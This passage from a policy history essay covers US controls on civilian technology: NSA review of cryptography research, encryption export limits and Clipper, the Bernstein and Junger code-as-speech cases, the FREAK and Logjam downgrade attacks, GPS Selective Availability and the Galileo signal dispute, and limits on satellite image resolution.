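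The argument was reasonable, but it depended on how much foreigners would learn from American papers that they could not find out for themselves. Inman could not say how much in public without revealing whose codes the NSA was reading. The argument also left out the value of good codes to American banks and companies, even though that value had persuaded the NSA to help with DES.

The council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which had more than 20 members from universities, industry and government. In February 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers on a narrow range of subjects to the NSA before publication. A board of five, with NSA members in the minority, would consider disputes. Hellman voted for the plan. Inman had lobbied him in private, and Hellman had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest in his work.

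Davida was the only dissenter. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm, and that restraints would discourage work civilians needed to protect their own data. He thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. The secrecy order he had received presumably made him less willing to trust the agency to restrain itself. He also testified in the hearings that led to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

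By 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers "without mishap", according to Technology's Stories. Johnson says the reviewers asked for very few changes and that authors could make most of them easily. The NSA helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's patent applications and began to fund outside research on codes. Hellman was among the first to apply.

Researchers had reason to comply because the review was narrow, it took little effort, and they could ignore it. Some believed Inman. In January 1982 Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, also warned scientists that Congress might impose harsher controls if they did not cooperate. Technology's Stories notes that voluntary review was much weaker than the mandatory system he had originally wanted, though he later presented the voluntary version to Congress as a model. The NSA's reported request in 2026 that AI laboratories pause their research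 on codes also relied on voluntary cooperation.

It is hard to tell how much the review system slowed research. The 25 papers are only the ones that people submitted, and nobody counted the projects that cautious graduate students dropped or the papers that authors trimmed beforehand. But public-key cryptography was already in print by 1977, and the system could not withdraw it.

A 1982 review by the National Academy of Sciences was less accommodating than the study group. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the review concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American security.

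### Britain's earlier discovery

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, thought of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. An anonymous wartime paper from Bell Laboratories gave him the idea. In 1970 he proved that two people could communicate secretly without sharing a key in advance, but he did not know how to do it in practice. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found a version of RSA in 1973, and a few months later his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a version of the method that Diffie and Hellman would publish.

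GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Inman claimed that the NSA had known of public-key methods ten years before Diffie and Hellman, but offered no evidence. The British papers are the only firm proof of an earlier discovery.

People with no access to classified work therefore found the general idea about six years after GCHQ did, and RSA about four years after. GCHQ stayed silent for another 20 years, which hid only the fact that it had been first. Even before the rediscovery, secrecy had gained GCHQ little, because computers were too slow to make the method convenient and the agency hardly used it.

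Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer, about 16 years from IBM's discovery, probably because far fewer outsiders were looking for it. By the mid-1970s anyone who wanted to link computers for business could see that delivering keys was a problem, but few people outside government spent their careers attacking ciphers. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and an idea that GCHQ or the NSA found and no outsider has rediscovered would still be secret. But the agencies were poor judges of which secrets were about to come out. NSA staff had Rivest's proposal and knew of the method he was about to find, but did not connect the two.

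## Encryption products, 1991–2000

The NSA never gained control over research on codes, but it had a much stronger hold on products. Nobody could sell encryption abroad without a licence, and the State Department relied on the NSA's advice about which products needed one. Inside the United States people could use whatever encryption they liked, and the government never seriously tried to get Congress to change this. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that it hardly needed to, because export licensing also kept strong encryption off the home market. Whitfield Diffie, the co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in freer exports. But a National Academies committee with many former officials reached the same conclusion about the domestic effect.

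### Encryption as a munition

The State Department had put encryption on the Munitions List, the official list of military goods, when governments were almost the only buyers. The entry covered any equipment or software that could keep information secret, whoever used it, and it stayed on the list long after other buyers had become common.

The listing mattered because munitions went through a different licensing system from dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The National Academies committee compared the two systems in 1996. For a dual-use product, the Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for a refusal, and might have to defend it before a judge. The law also required it to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product from another country. For munitions, the State Department had no deadline and could refuse on general grounds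 without telling the exporter why. No court could review the refusal, and the department could ignore foreign alternatives. It also required the name of the final customer, which companies selling through dealers often did not know.

Officials tried to distinguish civilian from military encryption by its strength. Diffie and Landau explain that this did not work because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. The government made some exceptions according to use. Banks could have strong encryption for money transactions, and by 1990 the Commerce Department had taken over responsibility for products that only checked a user's identity. American-controlled firms could usually get a licence for their own foreign offices, though one told the committee that it had waited more than a year for an approval that officials had described as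 no problem.

### The 40-bit limit

Export controls on mass-market software eased in 1992, when the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading seller of encryption software. A program could leave the Munitions List after a single review if it used either of two RSA algorithms, RC2 and RC4, with keys of no more than 40 bits. Programs could exchange those keys by public-key encryption, but only with public keys of up to 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones because an attacker can factor them instead of trying every possibility. The National Academies committee looked for a technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and attributed the limit to political compromise.

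Exportable software used 40-bit keys, which could keep out a casual snooper but not a determined student. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took an order form with a made-up name and address that someone had sent to the software company Netscape in "secure" mode, and found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000. That computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

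The limit was still a real concession by the NSA. Its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, and could not select encrypted messages by their content without decrypting them first. While few people used encryption, the agency could record every encrypted message as suspicious. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had been encrypted, however weakly, recording all the encrypted messages would have exceeded the agency's storage capacity.

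### One weak version worldwide

American companies were free to sell strong encryption at home and a weak version abroad. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and Canada, but it limited the downloadable version to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient, so they also got the weak encryption. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. Domestic customers could replace it with stronger encryption, but the National Academies committee expected that many would not bother.

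Two versions of the encryption itself cost little to write, but making, marketing and supporting two products that had to work with each other was expensive. American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, so few could afford to design for the home market alone. Selling a stronger version at home would also have made it obvious to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Companies would have paid these costs if enough Americans had demanded better security, but in the mid-1990s most did not.

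Uncertainty made companies more cautious still. The NSA usually decided within weeks of a formal application, but companies first had to negotiate with it over the product's design, and it would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist. The State Department also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface through which customers could add it. One large vendor therefore avoided building its software in separate modules, even though the connections between them were hidden from ordinary users. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

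Even the FBI, which favoured export controls, told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption within the United States. Diffie and Landau believe that this domestic effect had become at least as important to the government as the foreign one. The committee was more cautious, saying the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Whatever their purpose, the controls changed what Americans bought at home without a domestic law, which Congress would have had to debate.

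### Clipper and key recovery

The government also wanted strong encryption that it could read. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed replacing the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES) with Clipper, a chip with an 80-bit algorithm. An 80-bit key takes about 17 million times as long to find as a 56-bit one. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between federal agencies, an arrangement known as *key escrow*, and investigators could obtain the parts to decrypt messages.

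The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, but hardly anyone bought it. The administration had promised not to restrict domestic encryption, according to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, so Americans could keep using DES. Foreign companies had no reason to want a product whose keys the US government held. An outside researcher also found a flaw in the escrow scheme.

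Officials then tried to use the export rules to create the demand that Clipper lacked. In August 1995 they offered easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits, if someone held the keys in escrow. In autumn 1996 they made a broader offer, now calling escrow "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad reputation. Under this offer, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key-recovery systems in that time.

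As part of the same change, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which published its rules that December in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Encryption was now formally an ordinary dual-use technology, but the State Department's licensing staff moved with it, and the Justice Department gained a role. Commerce also denied encryption several exceptions that it gave other software, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). These covered programs that were already public, came from basic research, or were already available from foreign suppliers. The transfer could have forced the government to consider foreign availability, but the government wrote the rules to prevent that.

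In September 1998, before the two-year key recovery policy was due to end, the administration freed most 56-bit products for export without requiring key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the change as a retreat from the earlier requirements. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys. Engineers who argued that 56 bits were enough for most purposes persuaded few of them, because longer keys took almost no extra resources to use.

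### The evidence against the controls

Congress requested the National Academies study in response to the dispute over Clipper. Of the committee's 16 members, 13 had security clearances. The chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior State Department official under President Reagan, and many opponents of the controls expected the committee to side with the government. Instead it concluded in 1996 that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm. According to Tech Monitor, its main recommendations were that the government should make 56-bit products easy to export, raise the limit as technology improved, and not push key escrow aggressively. Officials who disagreed could hardly argue that the committee had not seen the secret evidence. The administration nevertheless announced its key-recovery bargain a few months later.

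Opponents of the controls also relied on a count of encryption products by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company. It had found 1,181 products worldwide by the end of March 1996, and said the foreign ones seemed about as good as the American ones. The total included American products; about 450 were foreign when the company briefed the committee. The company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious mistakes. A British product accepted a one-character key. A Danish one used DES but limited which characters a key could contain, which would leave many users with less than 40 bits of protection. American products were not obviously better, since a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected files from four of eight popular programs in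 under two hours.

The count's more important weakness was that it consisted largely of separate security programs, which few people used. Most people encrypt only when encryption is built into something they already have, such as a browser or word processor, and American companies dominated the market for such products. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption in it. The committee therefore accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, although it could not separate their effect from most users' lack of interest. It also noted that major powers made their own codes, so the controls could not affect them. The controls presumably held back smaller states, companies and private people.

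The remaining argument for 56-bit keys collapsed in July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, used a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. The machine cost less than an eightieth of the price of the one Diffie and Hellman designed in 1977. Intelligence agencies had presumably been able to build such a machine for years, but it was now public knowledge that a small organisation could too. Two months later the administration freed exports of products with 56-bit keys.

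### Code as speech

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and the government then dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect this was partly because MIT Press had published PGP's *source code*, the text that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read. To punish Zimmermann for putting the same text on the internet, the government would have had to explain why a book was different.

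The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint. He considered this absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned any suitable hash function into an encryption system. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the source code, for instructions in English and for the academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued.

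In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differed from other writing because it could control a machine. The majority answered that cryptographers used code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that code did not lose constitutional protection because it also had a practical function. It therefore held that the licensing rules restricted speech before publication without the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires. Officials had no clear limits on their discretion, they could escape the 90-day deadline by referring a case to the President, and a refused applicant had no right to go to court.

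The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software was speech, and it did not consider *object code*, the machine-readable form in which companies sell their products. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that nearly everyone who exported source code wanted to supply a working tool, and that Bernstein should have challenged only how the rules applied to his own work. Judge Bright joined the majority but found some merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

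On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein v. Department of Justice so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government had announced a new export policy two weeks earlier, and it later persuaded the court that the new rules had made the dispute moot. The rehearing did not take place, and the withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable ruling. He wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but might need a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge upheld the rules, reasoning that the code was mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges unanimously reversed that decision. They held that the First Amendment protects source code,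 comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

But the judges said that national security could outweigh free speech if the government showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would be an effective remedy. The record did not settle that question, so they sent the case back for the trial judge to consider under the new rules. *Junger* still binds the federal courts in four states. Neither case established whether the government may require a licence to publish software, a question that matters again now that the Commerce Department has applied its export rules to AI models.

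### The rule of January 2000

The new rules allowed American companies to sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere. The Bureau of Export Administration kept its embargo on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could also sell *retail* products, roughly those on general sale in large numbers, to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. A company had to submit most new products for one technical review. If the bureau did not object within 30 days, the company could begin selling to private customers without waiting for permission, as exporters previously had to.

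Programmers who published their source code without charging for its commercial use did not need a review. They only had to send the Bureau of Export Administration a copy of the code or an email with its web address. In October 2000 the bureau abolished the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of governments for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

Diffie and Landau call the rules a clever compromise and point out that the definition of "retail" excluded products for protecting large communications networks. Those networks were the main targets of American eavesdropping, so the NSA kept something it valued.

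### Why the government gave way

Commercial pressure through Congress probably determined when the administration relaxed the controls. The first bills to free encryption appeared in 1996 but had far too few votes to override a presidential veto. By 1999 a bill had passed all five House committees that had to consider it. On 16 September that year, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Gore was running for President and needed support from Silicon Valley. Changing the rules voluntarily also let the administration keep powers that a new law would have taken away. Export controls had little commercial effect in 1950, when there were few foreign customers for the goods. By the late 1990s, shops and banks were moving onto the internet, and the controls affected a large industry and its customers.

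The argument that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere was weak in 1996, as the National Academies committee had found, but it became stronger. Volunteers in many countries were writing *open-source* software, which anyone may copy and modify, so foreigners could add strong encryption to an American program exported without it. In 1998 American diplomats had persuaded 32 other governments to free mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union dropped controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners. That decision explains why Washington loosened its rules again that year, but it came too late to explain the first retreat, though American companies had already warned that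 it might happen.

The courts probably had a narrower influence. The *Bernstein* ruling came four months before Gore's announcement, and the government avoided a Supreme Court decision that might have gone against it. But the ruling covered only source code, and Netscape and Microsoft sold object code, so even a final defeat for the government would have left most controls on commercial products in place. The lawsuits more likely explain why the new rules were so generous to people who published source code.

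The NSA also seems to have resisted less than before. Officials publicly justified controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and child abusers, and their proposals came to suit police with warrants rather than an agency that intercepts foreign traffic in bulk. Diffie and Landau think that the intelligence agencies lost interest as a result. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and they needed it to be secure. Senior intelligence officials had told the National Academies committee that they expected encryption to reduce their access eventually. They wanted to delay that, and the controls did delay it, by perhaps eight years counting from the 1992 deal.

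The agency may also have expected to find other ways to read encrypted messages. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019) compared leaked NSA documents with the computation needed to break a common method of exchanging keys. The method uses a large prime number, and many systems share the same one. After one very large calculation for a single 1,024-bit prime, an agency could quickly decrypt connections to about two-thirds of the servers for one common type of virtual private network. The documents were consistent with the NSA having done this. But they date from years after 2000, so they do not show that anyone at the agency expected to do it when the controls ended.

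### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules left weak encryption in ordinary software. In the 1990s, American web servers had to work with domestic browsers that used strong encryption and foreign ones that used weak encryption. The designers of SSL, the system that protects web traffic, therefore let the browser and server negotiate which encryption to use. After 2000 the weak options served no purpose, but many servers still offered them.

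In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains how it worked. An attacker in the middle of a connection altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had not requested it. The attacker then factored the key and could read and change everything that followed. Factoring took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until they restarted, so factoring one key could expose many connections. The websites of the NSA, the White House and the IRS were vulnerable.

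Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for servers that accepted export-grade keys. On 3 March, 36.7 per cent of the secure web servers whose certificates browsers trusted accepted them, and a week later 6.5 per cent did. The first figure was high mostly because of companies such as Akamai, which deliver web pages for thousands of customers and could fix many servers at once. Among the million most popular sites, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent.

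Adrian and Bhargavan's team found a related attack, Logjam, in the same year. It exploited a flaw in the design of the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was at risk. Of the million most popular sites, 8.4 per cent of those with secure connections were vulnerable, and 92 per cent of these used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

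These figures are counts of exposed sites, and nobody has measured how many people lost data. Programmers and server administrators share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old options. But the options existed only because the export rules had required them, and the weakness was as useful to criminals and foreign spies as to the NSA.

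## GPS and its deliberate errors

The Defense Department could weaken civilian satellite navigation just by changing what its own satellites transmitted, whereas the US government had to control private companies' exports to weaken the encryption that foreigners could buy. The department had spent more than $10 billion over two decades on GPS, mainly to guide its own forces and weapons, and civilian users owned only their receivers.

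### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a coded radio signal, along with the time and details of its orbit. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study for the White House by the research organisation RAND, describes how a receiver uses these signals to find its position. The receiver generates the same code and measures how far it has to shift its copy to match the satellite's. The shift gives the signal's travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. Three distances would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect. Because it is not, the receiver measures a fourth satellite and solves for its three coordinates and its clock error.

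The method depends on very accurate satellite clocks. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a satellite clock error of a third of a millionth of a second makes the measured distance wrong by 100 metres. A receiver can work out its own clock error because that error affects all four distances equally, but it cannot work out a different error for each satellite. Whoever controls the satellites' clocks therefore controls how accurately everyone else can navigate.

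GPS satellites broadcast a simple code for civilians and a longer, more precise one for the armed forces, which the military has encrypted since 1994. In the 1990s most military receivers had to find the civilian code before they could lock on to their own, which later made it harder to deny the civilian signal to an enemy.

### Selective Availability

In the 1973 memo that set up the GPS programme, quoted in The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*, the Pentagon told the designers to consider civilian needs. They expected the civilian code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the Joint Chiefs of Staff then recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Defense Department set the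 limit at 500 metres, and in June 1983 it announced that it would allow 100.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered GPS to civilian aircraft as soon as the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. The Pentagon already intended to allow civilian use, so the offer made an existing plan a public promise, though popular accounts often say it opened a military system to the public. Later administrations extended the promise, and in 1991 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered the world a free service for at least ten years. The offer covered only the civilian service, which the Pentagon could still degrade.

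The US military degraded the civilian GPS signal through Selective Availability, which it switched on in March 1990. The main technique, *dither*, made the satellites' clocks run irregularly. Another, *epsilon*, put errors into the orbital data. Both were coded, so a military receiver with the right key could remove them. The errors also drifted, so civilians could not quickly average them out. Officially, a civilian receiver was within 100 metres of its true horizontal position about 95 per cent of the time, an error large enough to place a car on the wrong street. Without the deliberate errors, the official *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* put the figure at 20 metres, and many users did better.

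Less than six months after switching the errors on, the Pentagon had to switch them off. American troops were preparing to fight Iraq in a desert with few roads or landmarks and did not have enough military receivers, so the Pentagon hurriedly bought about 10,000 civilian ones from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems. Pace and colleagues report that close to 90 per cent of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial models, which Selective Availability would have made less accurate. The official *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points* record that the government set the error to zero in September 1990 and restored it on 1 July 1991. It set the error to zero again at the start of the 1994 operation in Haiti, also because too few troops had military equipment.

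Iraq could have used the accurate signal too, but American commanders evidently thought their own side would benefit far more. The war also made GPS better known to civilian buyers. In September 1991 the Commerce Department dropped most export licensing requirements for civilian receivers, while the government still treated encryption software as a munition.

### Differential correction

Civilians had meanwhile found a way around the errors, called *differential correction*. A ground station at a precisely known position calculates the error in each satellite's signal and broadcasts it, and nearby receivers subtract it. This removes natural errors as well as deliberate ones, so users with the right equipment could find their position to within one to seven metres, which is more accurate than the uncorrected signal even without Selective Availability.

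By 1995 commercial correction services covered most of the populated world. The Coast Guard was building a network of beacons for ships, the FAA was planning to broadcast corrections to aircraft from satellites, and the Army Corps of Engineers was working on a third system. Several US government agencies were therefore paying to remove an error that the Defense Department was introducing deliberately, and one of them, the Corps, was part of that department.

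The error still forced anyone who wanted better accuracy to use extra equipment. Stations had to update their corrections constantly because dither could change the apparent distance to a satellite by up to two metres every second. The National Research Council calculated that without dither, drift in a satellite's clock would take about 22 minutes to add an error of 20 centimetres.

### The 1995 studies

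The Defense Department argued that Selective Availability kept enemies from easily getting accurate positions. The deliberate errors could put an ordinary receiver off by up to 100 metres, compared with the department's estimate of about 30 metres without them. Officials thought adversaries were much more likely to use the plain signal than to set up differential correction, which took more skill. If an enemy did set up a correction station, American forces could jam or destroy it.

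The National Research Council committee rejected most of this. It argued that anyone able to build GPS-guided weapons could also install a small correction station in less than an hour, and that the station could transmit at such low power that it would be hard to find. Accuracy of 100 metres would also be enough for an enemy who wanted to terrorise a city with chemical weapons. The committee recommended jamming the civilian signal wherever there was fighting, which would defeat differential correction too. It wanted the government to set the error to zero immediately and give up the feature after three years. In the meantime the armed forces would get receivers that could find the military code directly, because otherwise American jamming would also disrupt American troops.

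Pace and colleagues accepted much of the same evidence but recommended keeping the feature for now. They found that it made little difference to ballistic missiles such as the Scud, because satellite guidance improved their accuracy by only 20 to 25 per cent and most of that gain was available from the degraded signal. They were more worried about future cruise missiles. They also doubted that better accuracy would do much for sales, since buyers cared more about price. Above all, they wanted the President to decide only after the military had demonstrated other ways to deny GPS to an enemy and the government had consulted its allies, some of whom might prefer to keep the errors.

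The studies therefore disagreed mainly about whether to give up Selective Availability before a replacement was ready, and less about whether it worked. The argument for waiting had some merit, because if a government switched the errors off in peacetime, millions of people would come to rely on the accurate signal, making it politically difficult to switch the errors back on in a crisis.

### The switch-off and regional denial

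Congress also pressed for a replacement. A clause in a defence authorisation bill, which appears in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, barred the Secretary of Defense from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless he submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces. (UNOLS is an association of American oceanographic laboratories, which used GPS at sea.)

In March 1996 President Clinton approved a directive, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), that stated an intention to end Selective Availability within ten years, giving the armed forces time to prepare. It also required the Defense Department to develop ways of preventing hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use. From 2000 the President would review the use of Selective Availability every year.

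Clinton ended the deliberate errors after the first review. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 1 May 2000), he said that he was acting on the Defense Secretary's recommendation, that threat assessments had found "minimal impact on national security", and that the military had demonstrated it could deny GPS signals in a particular region. Measurements in the official *Data From the First Week* show the error disappearing from every satellite within a minute or two, shortly after midnight in Washington. Existing receivers immediately became more accurate without modification. In 2007 the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the ability to add the errors, so a later president could not simply turn them back on once those satellites had replaced the old ones.

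By 2000, the government had several reasons to end the deliberate errors. More than four million receivers were in use, and differential correction had made the errors easy to avoid. The government also feared that keeping the errors would encourage other countries to build their own systems. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes much of the decision to this fear. But the government had had most of these reasons in 1996 and still waited. The difference in 2000 was that the military had a substitute, which was the condition Pace and colleagues had set. By then, civilians had used the degraded signal for about nine years. The Defense Department had reshaped the civilian service and delayed the accurate version, though users who could pay for corrections lost much less.

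Regional denial replaces an error at the satellite with interference on the ground. Selective Availability degraded the signal worldwide, so the Pentagon could not use it against one country without also affecting American motorists. A jammer affects only the area within its range, and it needs little power because GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground. That faintness also exposes receivers to interference from neighbouring radio networks.

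Jamming helps only if friendly forces can still navigate. The Pentagon therefore planned a new encrypted military signal, the *M-code*, with most of its power on either side of the civilian signal. US forces could then jam the middle of the band and keep using the edges. The plan depended on nobody else putting a civilian signal at the edges.

### The dispute over Galileo

The European Union had decided in 1998 to pursue its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, under civilian control. Lewis describes the motive as mainly political. European governments did not want to depend on a system that a foreign military could switch off. American officials thought there was no danger of that, suspected that Europe wanted commercial advantage, and thought it should spend the money on its armed forces.

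The proposed Galileo signals were a more practical problem. Justin Wastnage reported for FlightGlobal that the encrypted signal Europe planned for police and security services overlapped the frequencies of the M-code. If an enemy used Galileo, American forces could not jam it without also jamming their own signal.

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers. According to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), he said Galileo services in the M-code's frequencies would "significantly complicate" efforts to keep GPS available in a war while denying similar services to the enemy. He asked the defence ministers to pass his concerns to their transport counterparts, who were due to discuss Galileo six days later. The transport ministers failed to agree on the project, and EU leaders postponed the decision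 to March 2002.

It is unclear whether the letter caused the delay, since governments were also arguing about Galileo's cost and whether it was needed. *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, a European Commission paper carried by Times Higher Education, called the letter an "unjustified US action" but said, as Wolfowitz had, that acceptable solutions were possible. Lewis thinks the Pentagon wrongly assumed that European defence ministries had as much influence over civilian policy as it had in Washington, and that its approach probably backfired. The EU approved Galileo in March 2002. By 2003 American officials had accepted that they could not stop it. After failing to have it made a subsidiary part of GPS, they concentrated on the signals.

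Engineers describe these signals with a pair of numbers. In BOC(1,1), the first number means that the power peaks about one megahertz on either side of the centre of the band, and the second sets how widely the power spreads around each peak. Times Higher Education (2004) reported that by early 2004 the remaining disagreement was over Galileo's open signal for the public. Europe wanted BOC(1.5,1.5), which would give users the best accuracy. The Americans argued that jamming it would disrupt the M-code, and proposed BOC(1,1), which stays closer to the centre.

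The two sides signed an agreement at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex, 2011) gives Galileo's open signal the BOC(1,1) form and places the peaks of its encrypted government signal about 15 megahertz from the centre frequency, compared with about 10 for the M-code. The United States agreed to add BOC(1,1) to future GPS satellites so that a single receiver could easily use both systems.

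Europe gave up its preferred open signal, and with it some accuracy. It also accepted classified security criteria for Galileo's signals, though only member states with military secrecy agreements with Washington could read the criteria in full. If either side wants to change its signals, the other has three months to raise security concerns, and the two must then consult. The United States gave up its attempt to prevent a rival system and its hope that GPS would become the single world standard. Lewis describes the result as the adoption of a European signal structure in exchange for protection of the M-code. Europe seems to have conceded more than that, since the Americans had proposed BOC(1,1).

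The Pentagon had no legal power over Galileo and could not refuse it a licence, but it still got most of what it needed for regional denial. Its opposition to the whole project delayed Galileo by a few months at most. It did much better with a specific technical objection that European engineers could meet at modest cost, particularly because most EU members were also in NATO and their own forces relied on GPS.

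## Satellite images and maps

The Pentagon could degrade GPS because it owned the satellites. It had much less control over satellite photographs of the Earth, because foreign governments and later American companies had their own satellites. For most of the past 50 years the US government limited how much detail American companies could sell. The government loosened the limit whenever foreign competition made it look pointless.

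### What a satellite can see

The *resolution* of a satellite image is the width of ground that each pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. A family car takes up about eight square metres. At a resolution of 10 metres, one pixel covers 100 square metres, so the car can't be seen, though fields, runways, smoke plumes and large ships can. At one metre the car is a smudge of about eight pixels, which is enough to count the cars in a car park or tell a fighter from an airliner. At 25 centimetres it covers about 130 pixels. L3Harris (2023), a manufacturer of satellite cameras, says that images at 30 centimetres show a vehicle's type and colour and reveal large crowds, but don't show an individual person unless that person casts a distinctive shadow.

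Armies also care how old an image is. A month-old picture of an airbase still shows where the hangars are, but not which aircraft are there today. The American company Planet Labs photographs most of the Earth's land once a day with more than 200 satellites, so its images are useful to journalists and possibly to people choosing targets.

### The limit on American companies

In 1978 the Carter administration secretly barred American civilian satellites from taking images sharper than 10 metres. It wanted to protect the country's spy satellites, which had taken far more detailed pictures since the 1960s. The government did not acknowledge their operator, the National Reconnaissance Office, until 1992. The limit had little effect on civilians at first, because Landsat, the American civilian programme, had a resolution of only about 80 metres.

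| Year | Limit on American civilian images | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10 m, in a secret directive | Protection of spy satellites |
| 1988 | 10 m ceiling dropped | France's SPOT satellite sold 10 m images from 1986, and the Soviet Union sold 5 m images from 1987 |
| 1992 | No fixed figure; a new law eased licensing for private satellites | Attempts to commercialise Landsat had failed, and foreign sellers were gaining |
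| 1994 | 1 m allowed, with a power to interrupt service | Russia was selling 2 m images, and American spy satellite makers needed new customers |
| 1999 | 1 m images on sale | Launch of Ikonos, the first commercial satellite this sharp |
| 2000 | 50 cm allowed, with a 24-hour delay | Companies applied for sharper satellites |
| 2014 | 25 cm, after a short transition | The company DigitalGlobe applied, citing foreign competition |
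| 2020 | No general figure; restrictions depend on what foreign suppliers sell | Foreign companies had caught up |

The 1992 law gave the defence establishment more power than it has in export licensing. The Commerce Department issues the licence for a private imaging satellite, but the Secretary of Defense decides what conditions national security requires. An American company could not launch a satellite until the government had approved the licence terms. French and Russian sellers needed no such approval, so foreign competition repeatedly forced the United States to change its rules.

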